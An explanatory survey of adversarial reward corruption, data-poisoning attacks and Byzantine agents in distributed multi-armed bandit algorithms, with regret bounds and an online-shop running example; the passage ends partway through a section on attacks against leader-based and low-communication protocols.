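# Adversarial manipulation of rewards in distributed multi-armed bandits, and the defences against it

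## How several agents learn from shared rewards

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. Medical trials were an early motivation, because finding the better treatment means giving some patients the worse one. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines, advertisements and search results. In a distributed bandit, several learners face the same problem at once and share their observations. Each can then learn faster than it would alone, provided the rewards it receives from the others are accurate.

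In one example, an online shop runs M servers, and each server must decide which of K products to show each visitor. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) also uses the example of an online shop.

### One server on its own

The products are the arms, and a server pulls an arm when it shows that product. In each of T rounds, a visitor arrives, and the server pulls one arm and observes a reward of 1 if the visitor buys and 0 if not. The server learns nothing in that round about the products it did not show. Every arm a has an average reward μ(a), here the share of visitors who would buy the product. In the basic model, the stochastic bandit, each reward is an independent draw from the arm's distribution, which stays the same over time.

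Suppose that product A sells to 30% of visitors, B to 28% and C to 20%. The gap Δ(a) of an arm is the difference between the best average reward and its own, so B has a gap of 0.02 and C a gap of 0.10. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Each time the server shows C it loses a tenth of a sale on average, and in general

regret = sum over all arms a of Δ(a) × (expected number of pulls of a).

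A server's regret grows linearly if it keeps showing C to a fixed share of its visitors, and sublinearly if that share shrinks towards zero.

Some regret is unavoidable, because the server has to explore. Suppose it shows each product once and only C sells. If it then always shows the product with the best average so far, it will show C for ever, because the averages of A and B stay at zero and C's can never fall to zero.

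A crude remedy is to show each of the K products N times and then commit to the one with the highest average reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that the trial period adds at most KN to the regret. Afterwards, the observed averages are accurate to within about √(log T / N), so committing to the wrong product can add about that much regret in every remaining round. Choosing N to balance these two sources of regret gives a total of T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. This is sublinear, but the method is wasteful because the server shows a hopeless product to as many visitors during the trial as it shows a close rival.

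### The upper confidence bound

UCB algorithms let the rewards decide how much exploring each arm deserves. Let n(a) be the number of times the server has pulled arm a, and m(a) the average reward it has observed from it. After one pull of every arm, the server always pulls the arm with the highest value of

UCB(a) = m(a) + √(2 log T / n(a)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The square root is the confidence radius. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every observed average stays within its radius of the true average in all rounds. An arm can have a high UCB because it has paid well or because the server has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to pull it.

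It takes only a few lines to show that UCB gives up on poor arms. Let b be the best arm, assume that all averages are within their radii, and suppose that the server nevertheless pulls an inferior arm a. Then

μ(a) + 2√(2 log T / n(a)) ≥ UCB(a) ≥ UCB(b) ≥ μ(b).

The left inequality holds because m(a) exceeds μ(a) by at most one radius, the middle one because the server chose a, and the right one because m(b) falls short of μ(b) by at most one radius. Therefore Δ(a) is at most twice the radius of a, so n(a) is at most 8 log T / Δ(a)². Once n(a) exceeds this bound, the radius is too small for the server to choose a again.

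Over a million rounds this allows about 11,000 pulls of product C and about 276,000 of product B. Each pull of arm a adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the regret from one arm is at most about 8 log T / Δ(a), or roughly 1,100 lost sales for C and 5,500 for B. The bound is larger for B, even though each pull of it loses fewer sales, because B is closer to the best product and so may be pulled more often. Summed over the K arms, regret is at most of order K log T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap. No algorithm that does well on all such problems can improve on this logarithmic growth by more than a constant factor. The proof of the upper bound, however, depends on the observed averages being within their confidence radii of the true means.

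Arm elimination achieves the same order of regret as UCB. The agent pulls all remaining arms in turn and computes for each both an upper confidence bound and a lower one, m(a) minus the radius. It drops an arm as soon as that arm's upper bound falls below another arm's lower bound. The number of pulls is the same as before, since the agent keeps pulling an arm only while its confidence interval overlaps that of the best arm. Elimination is final, so an agent that wrongly drops the best arm collects no further rewards from it that could correct the error, whereas under UCB the agent can return to a neglected arm when its estimates of the others fall.

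### What cooperation gains

If all M servers run without sharing observations, each must pull product C 11,000 times, and total regret is of order MK log T for fixed gaps. If they pool every observation, n(a) counts the pulls of all servers together and the radius shrinks M times as fast. The whole shop then needs only 11,000 pulls of product C, or about 220 per server if there are 50 servers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* that pooling reduces total regret from order MK log T to order K log T.

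Each agent's regret drops to order K log T / (MΔ). Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, obtain this rate for UCB and for a form of arm elimination, even when agents are selfish. Their examples are drivers who supply data to a navigation system, hospitals that share trial data, and language-model agents that could exchange what they have tried. In each case, a participant would rather let others explore. Their mechanism therefore withholds the shared rewards from any agent that does not pull its assigned arm.

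As Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributed Bandit Learning*, a single learner with MT rounds could imitate anything that M agents do in T rounds. So under any protocol, the group's total regret is at least the best that a single learner can achieve over MT rounds.

The plainest way to pool is CO-UCB, short for cooperative UCB, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents*. Every agent keeps a count n(a) and an average m(a) for each arm, made up of its own rewards and all those it has received. In its turn it

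- pulls the arm with the highest value of m(a) + √(α log t / (2n(a))), where t is the current round and α is a constant above 2;
- updates its count and average with the reward;
- broadcasts the arm and the reward to every other agent that can use that arm, and these update their own figures in the same way.

The main term of the total regret is at most the sum of 6α log T / Δ(a) over the inferior arms, a bound that does not include M. Yang, Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order. They tested the algorithm on click rates from real advertisements, using 5 to 105 agents and 20 arms, six of which were available to each agent. Total regret rose steeply with the number of agents when they worked alone, but stayed level beyond 65 agents when they cooperated.

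The gain depends on rewards arriving in time. When the same researchers delayed messages by 1,000 to 5,000 rounds on average, in runs of 30,000 rounds, the regret of an elimination-based version rose towards that of agents working alone. CO-UCB also sends a great many messages. If all agents act in every round, it sends about M²T, or some 2.5 billion for 50 servers and a million rounds.

### Who sends what to whom

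Much of the later work on cooperative bandits aims to keep the benefit of sharing rewards while sending less data. One option is for the agents to report to a central server, which shows no products itself. The server then sends back a common estimate or assigns them arms to pull.

Another approach is to make one agent the leader. In the algorithm from *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Proutiere and Wang, 2019), only the leader explores. It tells the followers when its set of best arms changes, and it ignores the rewards they collect. (Unlike the shop's servers, agents in this model get nothing when they pull the same arm at once, but the servers could divide the work the same way.) In *When to Call Your Neighbor?* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2021), a follower copies the last action it has observed from its leader, and reports the reward back to the leader if the leader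 had classed that arm as inferior.

*Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) compares a leader-follower algorithm, DPE2, with fully distributed algorithms, in which all agents explore. Total regret is of order K log T in both designs. Under DPE2 the leader incurs nearly all of it, whereas the best distributed algorithms keep each agent's regret to order (K/M) log T. The uneven split may not matter to a shop, which cares about total sales, but in a swarm of drones one badly performing member can endanger the rest.

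Agents may also be limited to communicating with their neighbours in a network. *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits* (Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) presents an early cooperative UCB algorithm in which agents combine their estimates with those of their neighbours, and the uncertainty bonus accounts for how fast information travels through the network. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026) extends the idea to one-way links. Each agent keeps a running total of rewards and pulls for every arm, and in each round it divides both totals between itself and the agents it can send to. The portions add up to the whole, so the network neither loses rewards nor counts them twice, and the ratio of rewards to pulls approaches the average over all agents. In simulations with six agents and seven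 arms, total regret was far lower than when agents ran UCB alone.

The content of the messages is a separate choice from their route. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, distinguishes raw samples, summaries and recommendations. An agent that shares raw samples sends each arm it pulls and the reward, and the recipients add them to their own data, as in CO-UCB. A summary gives the number of pulls and the sum of rewards for each arm, which are enough to compute the pooled average. A recommendation contains only the name of an arm.

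Sharing summaries can greatly reduce communication, because agents need not send them in every round. In DoE-bandit, the elimination algorithm of Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, an agent calls for an exchange only when its estimate for an arm differs from the last common average by more than a set tolerance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The expected number of messages is of order KM log(1/Δ), which does not grow with T, and every agent still gets the full benefit of pooling. However, the regret has a larger constant, and in a test with 50 agents and 100 arms, several UCB-based algorithms had lower total regret.

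Recommendations carry the least information, and the agents have to divide the exploring differently. Vial and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that give each agent a permanent "sticky set" of about K/M arms to explore. With 100 products and 50 servers, each server explores two products. From time to time, an agent asks a random neighbour which arm it believes is best and adds that arm to those it plays. The agent whose sticky set contains the actual best arm eventually identifies and recommends it, and the recommendation spreads from neighbour to neighbour. From then on, each agent in effect faces a bandit with about K/M arms. Its regret is of order (K/M) log T / Δ, plus the regret from the time the recommendation takes to spread, which does not depend on T.

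### Agents with different arms

So far every server could show every product, which is called the homogeneous setting. In the heterogeneous setting, each agent has its own subset of arms. For example, some servers might handle countries where the shop cannot ship product A. Each agent's regret is then relative to the best arm in its own subset, so product B is the right choice for a server that cannot show A but a mistake for neighbours that can.

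Cooperation still helps wherever the subsets overlap. CO-UCB works as before, except that an agent sends each reward only to the agents that can pull the same arm. The relevant gap for an arm is now the smallest among the agents for which that arm is inferior. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested ten agents on a set of 100 arms, giving each agent between 10 arms (no overlap) and all 100 (complete overlap). The advantage over working alone grew with the overlap.

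In all of these designs, an agent acts on rewards that it did not observe. A follower relies on its leader to identify the best arm. In the network of Makridis and Charalambous, an agent's estimate for an arm outside its subset consists entirely of what its neighbours send. Under CO-UCB with 50 identical servers, about 49 of every 50 rewards in a server's averages come from other servers, and Yang, Chen and colleagues assume that the agents broadcast them truthfully. A server could not easily check this. After its own 220 pulls of product C, the confidence radius from those pulls alone is about 0.35, more than three times the gap of 0.10 between C and the best product. Cooperation spares the server the extra pulls that would have let it discover for itself that C is inferior.

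## Where an adversary can interfere, and how its power is measured

Suppose a visitor to server 1 sees product A and buys it. Server 1 records a reward of 1 and broadcasts it. Server 2 includes this reward in its own average for A, and the higher average makes server 2 a little more likely to show A next. An adversary who wants the shop to show A less often can interfere at several points in this process.

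The earliest point at which an adversary can interfere is the observation. If the adversary turns the purchase into a non-purchase before server 1 records it, server 1's estimate for product A is wrong, and the server passes on the false reward even though it follows the algorithm correctly. Under CO-UCB, all 50 servers then have the same error in their averages.

The adversary can instead leave the record intact and falsify the message, by tampering with the connection or taking over server 1. A server under hostile control can also send conflicting reports, telling server 2 that there was a purchase and server 3 that there was none. Where servers exchange summaries, one false message can have a large effect, because it includes the number of pulls behind the average. Early on, a false report of 10,000 showings of A without a sale outweighs the few hundred showings an honest server has made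 itself. A recommendation contains no figures to falsify, but a bad one still leads the recipient to try a worse product on some of its visitors.

Participants also affect one another through the arms they pull. A follower copies its leader, and in some models agents that pull the same arm at the same time share its reward or get nothing. One agent can therefore harm another without sending false data. In contextual bandits, where the learner also sees facts about each visitor, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the adversary can also falsify those facts or replace the arm the learner chose.

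### Who could do this

Click fraud is the standard example of reward manipulation. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that repeatedly runs searches to trigger a certain advertisement but never clicks on it. The advertisement's click rate falls, and the learning algorithm shows a competitor's instead. They also mention fake restaurant reviews and construction next door that temporarily makes a restaurant less pleasant. The construction is not an attack, but the misleading ratings it causes have the same effect. Shi adds faulty sensors and compromised telemetry (measurements that devices send back automatically).

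Sharing spreads manipulated data to more agents. In *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the agents are platform operators in different jurisdictions who pool product ratings, and merchants post fake ratings to promote their own goods or harm a rival's. The agents themselves may also be hostile. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of advertising firms that exchange click rates, one of which wants to spread divisive content. It also describes a computer network whose members learn where they can send data successfully, but some members run malicious code.

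These are illustrations, and none of these papers documents an attack on a distributed bandit in use. Researchers also disagree about how realistic the usual attack models are. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that most of these models let the attacker overwrite genuine feedback in every round. An attacker can open fake accounts but cannot rewrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, so in their model the attacker only adds records. Each record must be a valid rating or click, but it can be for any arm at any time, and the learner treats it as genuine.

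Suppose that 1,000 visitors have seen product A and 300 have bought it. To make its sales rate look like 20%, an attacker who can edit records has to erase 100 purchases. One who can only add records needs 500 fake visits without a purchase, giving 300 sales in 1,500 visits. The fake visits also raise the count n(A), which shrinks the uncertainty bonus and makes UCB even less likely to try A again. Zeng and colleagues measure the size of such an attack both by the number of fake records, here 500, and by the total distance of their rewards from the arm's true average, here 500 × 0.3 = 150. They prove that an attacker who can only add records can still steer UCB and several other algorithms to a target arm while both measures stay sublinear, provided the lowest valid reward is far enough below the target arm's average.

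### A limit on the total change

Most of the theory lets the adversary edit rewards but limits the total amount of editing. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this corruption model for a single learner, and Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, extended it to several agents. Each round t has three steps:

1. The environment draws a reward r(i, t, a) for every agent i and every arm a, including the arms that nobody will pull.
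2. The adversary sees all these rewards, as well as everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces each with a value r′(i, t, a) of its choice.
3. Each agent pulls an arm and observes the altered reward of that arm only.

The corruption budget C, which has nothing to do with product C, is an upper limit on

sum over all agents i and rounds t of max over arms a of |r′(i, t, a) − r(i, t, a)|.

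Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary can use at most one unit of its budget per agent per round. With a budget of 100, it can turn 100 purchases into non-purchases, at one server or spread over all of them. If it alters several arms for the same agent in the same round, the formula counts only the largest change, because it takes the maximum. That change counts even if the agent then pulls an arm whose reward the adversary left unchanged.

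Regret is still calculated from the true average rewards, because the shop loses real sales when it neglects a good product. The agents usually do not know C.

In this model the adversary acts before it knows which arm the learner will pull. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, let the changes depend on the learner's choices in earlier rounds but not in the current one. Lykouris and colleagues also let the adversary know the probability that the learner will pull each arm. This restriction therefore protects only a learner that chooses partly at random. UCB does not choose at random, so an adversary with the same data can calculate the next pull and alter only that reward.

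In attack models, the agent pulls an arm first, and the adversary sees the arm and its reward before deciding what the agent will observe. The attack cost counts only changes to the pulled arm's reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, give such an adversary a fixed budget C, as in the corruption model. In Zuo and colleagues' multi-agent version, the attacker observes all agents' rewards but changes them only for a subset of agents it selects. It has no fixed budget, and the attack succeeds if its cost grows sublinearly in T while the agents pull the target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds.

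*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) notes that research on defences typically assumes a weaker adversary than research on attacks does, one that cannot see the learner's action before interfering. A defence with a proven guarantee against corruption may therefore fail against a published attack, even if the attack stays within the budget that the guarantee covers.

### Byzantine agents

No budget limits what a Byzantine agent can do. It may pull any arm, send any numbers, and send different numbers to different neighbours. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, also assume that it has complete knowledge of the system. The model instead limits the number of such agents. Zhu and colleagues allow at most f of them among the neighbours of any one agent, and Mitra, Adibi and colleagues allow any share below half of all agents. The honest agents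 do not know which of the others are Byzantine, but in both cases the algorithm needs to know the limit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness, though a common one in the field.

Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat both corruption and Byzantine agents, and describe Byzantine agents as acting as if they had an infinite corruption budget. Under corruption, the regret of all agents counts because every agent is a victim, but in the Byzantine model only the regret of honest agents counts, because a Byzantine agent can pull bad arms on purpose forever. Their corruption model limits both the adversary's budget, C, and the share of each agent's neighbours it can reach.

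| Model | What the adversary alters | What it sees first | What limits it | Whose regret counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, as in Liu and colleagues | Rewards of any arm at any agent | Past choices and all true rewards, but not the current pulls | Total change C, counting the largest change to any arm | All agents |
| Attack, as in Wang and colleagues (one learner) and Zuo and colleagues (several) | Rewards of pulled arms; with several agents, only at those selected | The current pulls and their rewards | Total change to the rewards of pulled arms | All agents |
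| Fake data, as in Zeng and colleagues | Nothing genuine; it adds false records | The learner's record so far | Number of fake records and range of valid rewards | The single learner |
| Byzantine agents, as in Mitra and colleagues | Messages and pulls of the Byzantine agents | Everything | Share of Byzantine agents | Honest agents only |

### The advantage of moving second

Wang and colleagues worked out how the order of moves affects a single learner's regret. If the learner knows the budget C, an adversary that sees the chosen arm before acting can add regret of order KC, while one that must act before the choice can add only order C.

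A simple example proves the larger figure. Suppose that one of the K arms, the good arm, always gives a small reward ε and the others always give zero. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to zero, which its budget C allows C/ε times. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros and cannot rule out any arm it has pulled at most C/ε times. After KC/(2ε) rounds, at least half of the arms have been pulled no more than that, and the good arm may be among them. If it is, the learner has lost ε in all but at most C/ε rounds, so its regret is about KC/2 when K is large.

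An adversary that moves first cannot save its budget in this way. To hide the rewarding arm from a learner that chooses at random, it must change that arm's reward in every round. The budget runs out after C/ε rounds, and by then the learner has lost at most C.

Di and Gu (2026) report in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that Bogunovic and colleagues had obtained a lower bound of the same order in 2021. In a linear bandit, an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the ordinary bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own feature. The corruption term again depends on the order of moves. It is of order √d × C if the adversary acts before the learner draws its arm, and d × C if the adversary acts afterwards.

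Di and Gu explain how an adversary that moves second can exploit a randomised algorithm. Many such algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of having pulled that arm, to compensate for observing some arms less often. If the learner pulls an arm with probability 1/100, the adversary can wait for that pull, and each unit of change then shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary that moves first would get this effect in only one round in a hundred on average, so its average effect per unit stays at 1. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids the division. With a known budget, it reduces the corruption term to order dC, apart from logarithmic factors, and its remaining regret matches the best known rate without corruption. This holds even if the true rewards change arbitrarily over time.

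For the ordinary bandit, arm elimination is enough to match the lower bound when the learner knows C. Changes that add up to C can shift an average of n(a) rewards by at most C/n(a), so the learner widens each confidence radius by that amount. It can then drop an inferior arm a after a number of pulls of order

log T / Δ(a)² + C / Δ(a).

The arm therefore adds regret of order log T / Δ(a) + C. Over all K arms, corruption adds regret of order KC. Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed the wider radius, but their analysis gave a larger corruption term, C/Δ(a), for each arm.

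### When the learner does not know the budget

A learner that underestimates the attacker's budget can fail completely. Wang and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that if an algorithm has regret R without an attack, some attack with a budget of order R can force it into linear regret. The attacker makes the best arm look inferior. A good algorithm then rarely pulls that arm, and the attacker uses its budget only on those pulls.

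In the shop, an attacker who sees each pull can erase one in three purchases of product A, so that A appears to sell to 20% of visitors. B then appears to be the best product to a UCB server working alone, with A behind by a gap of 0.08. By the bound for inferior arms, the server shows A at most about 17,300 times in a million rounds. The attacker therefore erases at most about 1,700 purchases, while the server loses about 20,000 sales because it shows B to nearly everyone. The faster an algorithm stops choosing poor arms, the fewer rewards the attacker has to alter. An attacker with a logarithmic budget can therefore do lasting harm to an algorithm that has logarithmic regret when it is not attacked.

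This rules out the kind of guarantee available against corruption. For a single agent, Liu and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order C plus a term that grows only with powers of log T, and it does not need C as an input. To protect itself against an adversary that moves second, the learner has to accept higher regret when there is no attack.

One of Wang and colleagues' algorithms divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last, and generally halves the attack budget it assumes from one phase to the next. Once the assumed budget is too low, the algorithm may drop the best arm, but the arms that remain are nearly as good. The algorithm's regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. The square on C is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret without an attack is of order √T, because a budget of order √T is then enough to force regret of order T.

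Their second approach runs many copies of the elimination algorithm, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which copy to follow. Depending on how it selects the copy, its expected regret is of order √(KC) × T^(2/3) or KC√T, again up to logarithmic factors. The phase-based algorithm has the best guarantee for small budgets, but the √(KC) × T^(2/3) guarantee is the best once C exceeds about T^(4/9). Over a million rounds with few arms, that threshold is a budget of roughly 460 if constants and logarithms are ignored. By the same rough estimate, the phase-based guarantee becomes useless at a budget of 1,000 and the √(KC) × T^(2/3) guarantee at 10,000.

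### Regret that no algorithm can avoid

Choosing at random can remove the factor K from the regret when the adversary moves first, but regret of order C remains. Suppose the shop sells only products A and B and does not know which is better. If an adversary erases one in fifteen purchases of A, both products appear to sell to 28% of visitors, and a server can only guess between them. Always favouring A would be right in this case, but it would lose twice as much as guessing if B were the better product.

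This disguise uses an average of 0.02 units of the budget per visitor. It loses the shop an average of 0.01 sales per visitor, because half of the guesses are wrong. A budget of 1,000 therefore lasts for 50,000 visitors and loses the shop about 500 sales. Lykouris and colleagues give the argument for a gap of 1, where C rounds of disguise lead to a regret of C/2. The number of servers doesn't change the total, since 50 servers lose sales 50 times as fast but also use up the budget 50 times as fast. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of agents, an algorithm with logarithmic regret in the absence of corruption has an expected total regret of at least order C on some corrupted problems.

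An adversary whose budget grows in proportion to MT, the total number of pulls, can hide the difference between A and B indefinitely. For example, when fifty servers receive 50 million visitors over a million rounds, a budget of about 1 million is enough. The servers then collect the same data whichever product is better, so no method of sharing or filtering can help them. Shi states more generally that, with a budget of order MT, sublinear regret is impossible unless the agents can obtain some rewards that they know to be clean. Random interference can also make sublinear regret impossible. Mitra and colleagues cite a lower bound of order ηT for a single learner when the adversary can alter the reward in each round with a fixed probability η.

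Ten Byzantine servers among the 50 could send 10 million false rewards in the same period, ten times as many as that adversary needed, without stopping the others from learning. The other 40 servers observe true rewards in every round, so any of them can ignore all messages and run UCB on its own data, with regret of order K log T / Δ. This would work even if most of the servers were Byzantine. The limit on their number matters only for whether the honest servers can still gain from sharing.

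Mitra and colleagues show that honest agents can still benefit from cooperating if fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, because the central server receives clean data in every round, although it does not know which agents sent it. In their linear model, if a share β of the M agents is Byzantine, each honest agent has regret of order (β + 1/√M) × √T over T rounds, for a fixed number of features and up to logarithmic factors. An agent working alone has regret of order √T. With ten Byzantine agents among 50, β + 1/√M is 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34, so cooperation still removes about two thirds of the regret if constants are ignored. A larger network with the same share of Byzantine agents would reduce only the 0.14. Mitra and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of order β√T.

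## Steering many agents by changing the rewards of a few

The known attacks on cooperating agents extend an attack on a single learner. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed how an attacker who doesn't know the average rewards in advance can make a UCB learner pull a target arm in nearly every round. The attacker acts after the learner pulls an arm. They point out that large systems often select arms, collect rewards and update the learning algorithm in separate modules, so an attacker could alter the rewards as they pass between modules.

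### Lowering every arm except the target

Suppose an attacker wants a single server to show product C, which sells to 20% of visitors, while A sells to 30% and B to 28%. If the attacker knows these rates, it can erase half of A's purchases and slightly under half of B's, making both appear to sell to 15%. The server then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which C is the best arm by 0.05, and UCB solves it correctly. The bound for inferior arms implies that UCB shows A and B at most about 44,000 times each in a million rounds. The attacker therefore erases at most about 12,400 purchases, and the server loses at least 91,000 sales.

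Raising the reward of C would take far more manipulation than lowering the rewards of the other arms, which the server rarely pulls once their rewards are lowered. To make C appear to sell to 35%, the attacker would have to add an average of 0.15 purchases per showing. A successful attack makes the server show C in almost every round, so the attacker would have to add about 150,000 fake purchases in total. This number grows linearly with T.

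An attacker who does not know the rates could subtract a fixed amount from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues show that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between another arm and the target, and an amount far above the gap wastes effort. They therefore let the attacker adapt. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker lowers the reward just enough that the observed averages satisfy

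m(a) ≤ m(target) − 2β(n(target)) − Δ0.

Here Δ0 is a margin that the attacker chooses, and β(n) is a confidence radius for an average of n rewards:

β(n) = σ√((2/n) × log(π²Kn²/(3δ))),

where σ measures the spread of the rewards and δ is the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, all averages of true rewards stay within their radii in every round.

The term 2β(n(target)) makes one correction last until the learner next pulls a. The target's observed average may now be up to β above its true average, and may later fall up to β below it. Subtracting both amounts keeps a's average at least Δ0 below the target's even then. UCB returns to a only when a's uncertainty bonus makes up for the margin, which happens O(log T) times. The attack cost is of order K log T for fixed gaps and a fixed margin.

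In simulations with two arms, Jun and colleagues' attack made UCB pull the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. They also attacked ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the highest observed average but sometimes picks one at random. Over 10,000 rounds, it pulled the worse arm 9,994 times with the attack and six times without it.

These attacks are designed for particular algorithms. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removes this restriction. The attacker keeps its own averages of the true rewards and uses them to estimate how far each arm is above the target. It then subtracts that estimate, plus the confidence radii of both averages, from every non-target reward. The target now appears best to the learner, so any algorithm with logarithmic regret ends up pulling it, and the attacker changes the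 rewards by a total of order K log T. In Liu and Shroff's tests against UCB, however, this attack required a much larger total change than the attack by Jun and colleagues.

Liu and Shroff also consider a news website that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who can edit the day's data can compute the smallest sufficient change by solving a standard optimisation problem. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data. The necessary changes were below 10% of the size of the rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, which pulls the arm with the highest value in a random draw from its current beliefs. (Size here means the square root of the sum of squares.)

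### One agent's rewards, every agent's choices

With M agents, the attacker could repeat this attack on each of them. Zuo and colleagues show that under CO-UCB, where agents pool every reward, the attacker needs to alter only one agent's rewards. The attacker watches all agents and uses the same inequality, but m and n are now the pooled averages and counts. When the attacked agent pulls a non-target arm, the attacker changes its reward by the amount needed to make the inequality hold.

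In the homogeneous setting, all agents have the same arms and pooled data, so they have the same UCB values and, apart from ties, choose the same arm. If the other agents pull product A, the attacked agent does too, which lets the attacker change its reward for A whenever it needs to.

The limit on non-target pulls follows from comparing two UCB values. Suppose the agents pull a non-target arm a in round t. Its UCB must then have been at least as high as the target's:

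m(a) + √(α log t / (2n(a))) ≥ m(target) + √(α log t / (2n(target))),

where α is the confidence parameter of CO-UCB. The attacker corrected the average of a when the agents last pulled it, and the target's average has remained at least Δ0 higher since then. The bonus of a must therefore exceed the target's bonus by at least Δ0, which is possible only if

√(α log t / (2n(a))) ≥ Δ0, or n(a) ≤ α log t / (2Δ0²).

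So all agents together pull the K − 1 non-target arms at most α(K−1) log T / (2Δ0²) times, and the rest of the MT pulls go to the target. The paper's theorem has T in place of MT, but its proof gives MT. On each non-target pull, the attacker has to offset the arm's gap to the target, the margin, and a few confidence radii. Its changes to the rewards total order K log T.

The damage grows with M, but neither bound does, because each counts the pulls of all agents together. In the shop example with 50 servers, a million rounds, α = 4 and a margin of 0.05, the servers show A and B at most about 11,000 times each, or 220 times per server. They show C to nearly all of their 50 million visitors and lose about 5 million sales. By the same theorem, the attack cost is at most roughly 6,000 purchases. Each server stops showing A after a short trial because the other servers' rewards also make A look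 poor.

The claim that the cost does not depend on M has a small gap. The proof bounds an arm's pull count just before the round in which agents pull it for the last time. Up to M agents can pull it in that round, so the final count can be M higher, and the attacker must offset those rewards too. This adds a term of order KM to both the number of pulls and the cost. This term does not grow with T, so it matters little in a long run with few agents.

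The size of each change is a more serious difficulty. When all 50 servers show A in the same round, about 15 of them record a purchase. To keep A's average at 15%, the attacker must subtract about 7.5 from a single server's reward, which can only be 0 or 1. Zuo and colleagues allow rewards of any size, as Jun and colleagues did. In the shop, an attacker who can only erase purchases must interfere at more than a third of the servers to bring A's average from 30% to below 20%. The attacker could also spread the same total change over all 50 servers, which would keep every altered reward valid.

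The experiment with identical arm sets used 20 agents, 20 arms, 100,000 rounds and normally distributed rewards, with α = 4 and a margin of 0.1. Zuo and colleagues compared an attack on one agent with an attack on all 20. Both made the agents pull the worst arm almost always, with nearly the same regret and the same total change to the rewards. Attacking more agents gave almost no advantage here, where the attacker could change any single reward by as much as necessary.

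### Choosing the margin

The limit on non-target pulls is very sensitive to Δ0. The following figures are for K = 20, α = 10, T = 100,000 and 20 agents, which make 2 million pulls in total. The cost column gives the leading term of the bound and assumes that each non-target arm's average reward is 2.5 higher than the target's. This is plausible for the experiments, in which average rewards lay between 0 and 5.

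| Margin Δ0 | Limit on non-target pulls | Share of all pulls | Reduction per non-target pull | Leading term of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 437,000 | 22% | 2.55 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1 | 109,000 | 5.5% | 2.6 | 284,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,400 | 0.2% | 3.0 | 13,000 |

A margin ten times as large reduces the limit by a factor of 100. The attacker has to change the reward more on each non-target pull, but only slightly more when the gaps are already large, so the total change to the rewards also falls. With a margin of 0.05, the theorem guarantees little over such a short run, since the agents could still spend more than a fifth of their pulls on other arms.

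Once the agents pull each non-target arm only a few times, increasing the margin further only makes those few reward changes larger. For a single UCB learner and a known number of rounds, Jun and colleagues find that the best margin is of order σ√log T, which reduces the attack cost to order Kσ√log T. Keeping the altered rewards valid imposes a stricter limit. In the shop, product C sells to 20% of visitors and no product can appear to sell to fewer than 0%, so the margin has to stay below 0.20. Large changes are also easier to detect.

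### Leaders and infrequent messages

Reducing communication does not stop the attack. Zuo and colleagues apply it to UCB-TCOM, in which all agents pull the same arm for a phase and share their data only at the end. The phase ends when the arm's total number of pulls has grown by a fixed factor. During the phase, the agents use old averages, but the attacker observes every reward and can calculate the new average. It adjusts the attacked agent's rewards so that this average satisfies the inequality when the agents next share data. The limit on non-target pulls is still of order K log T / Δ0², multiplied by the growth factor.

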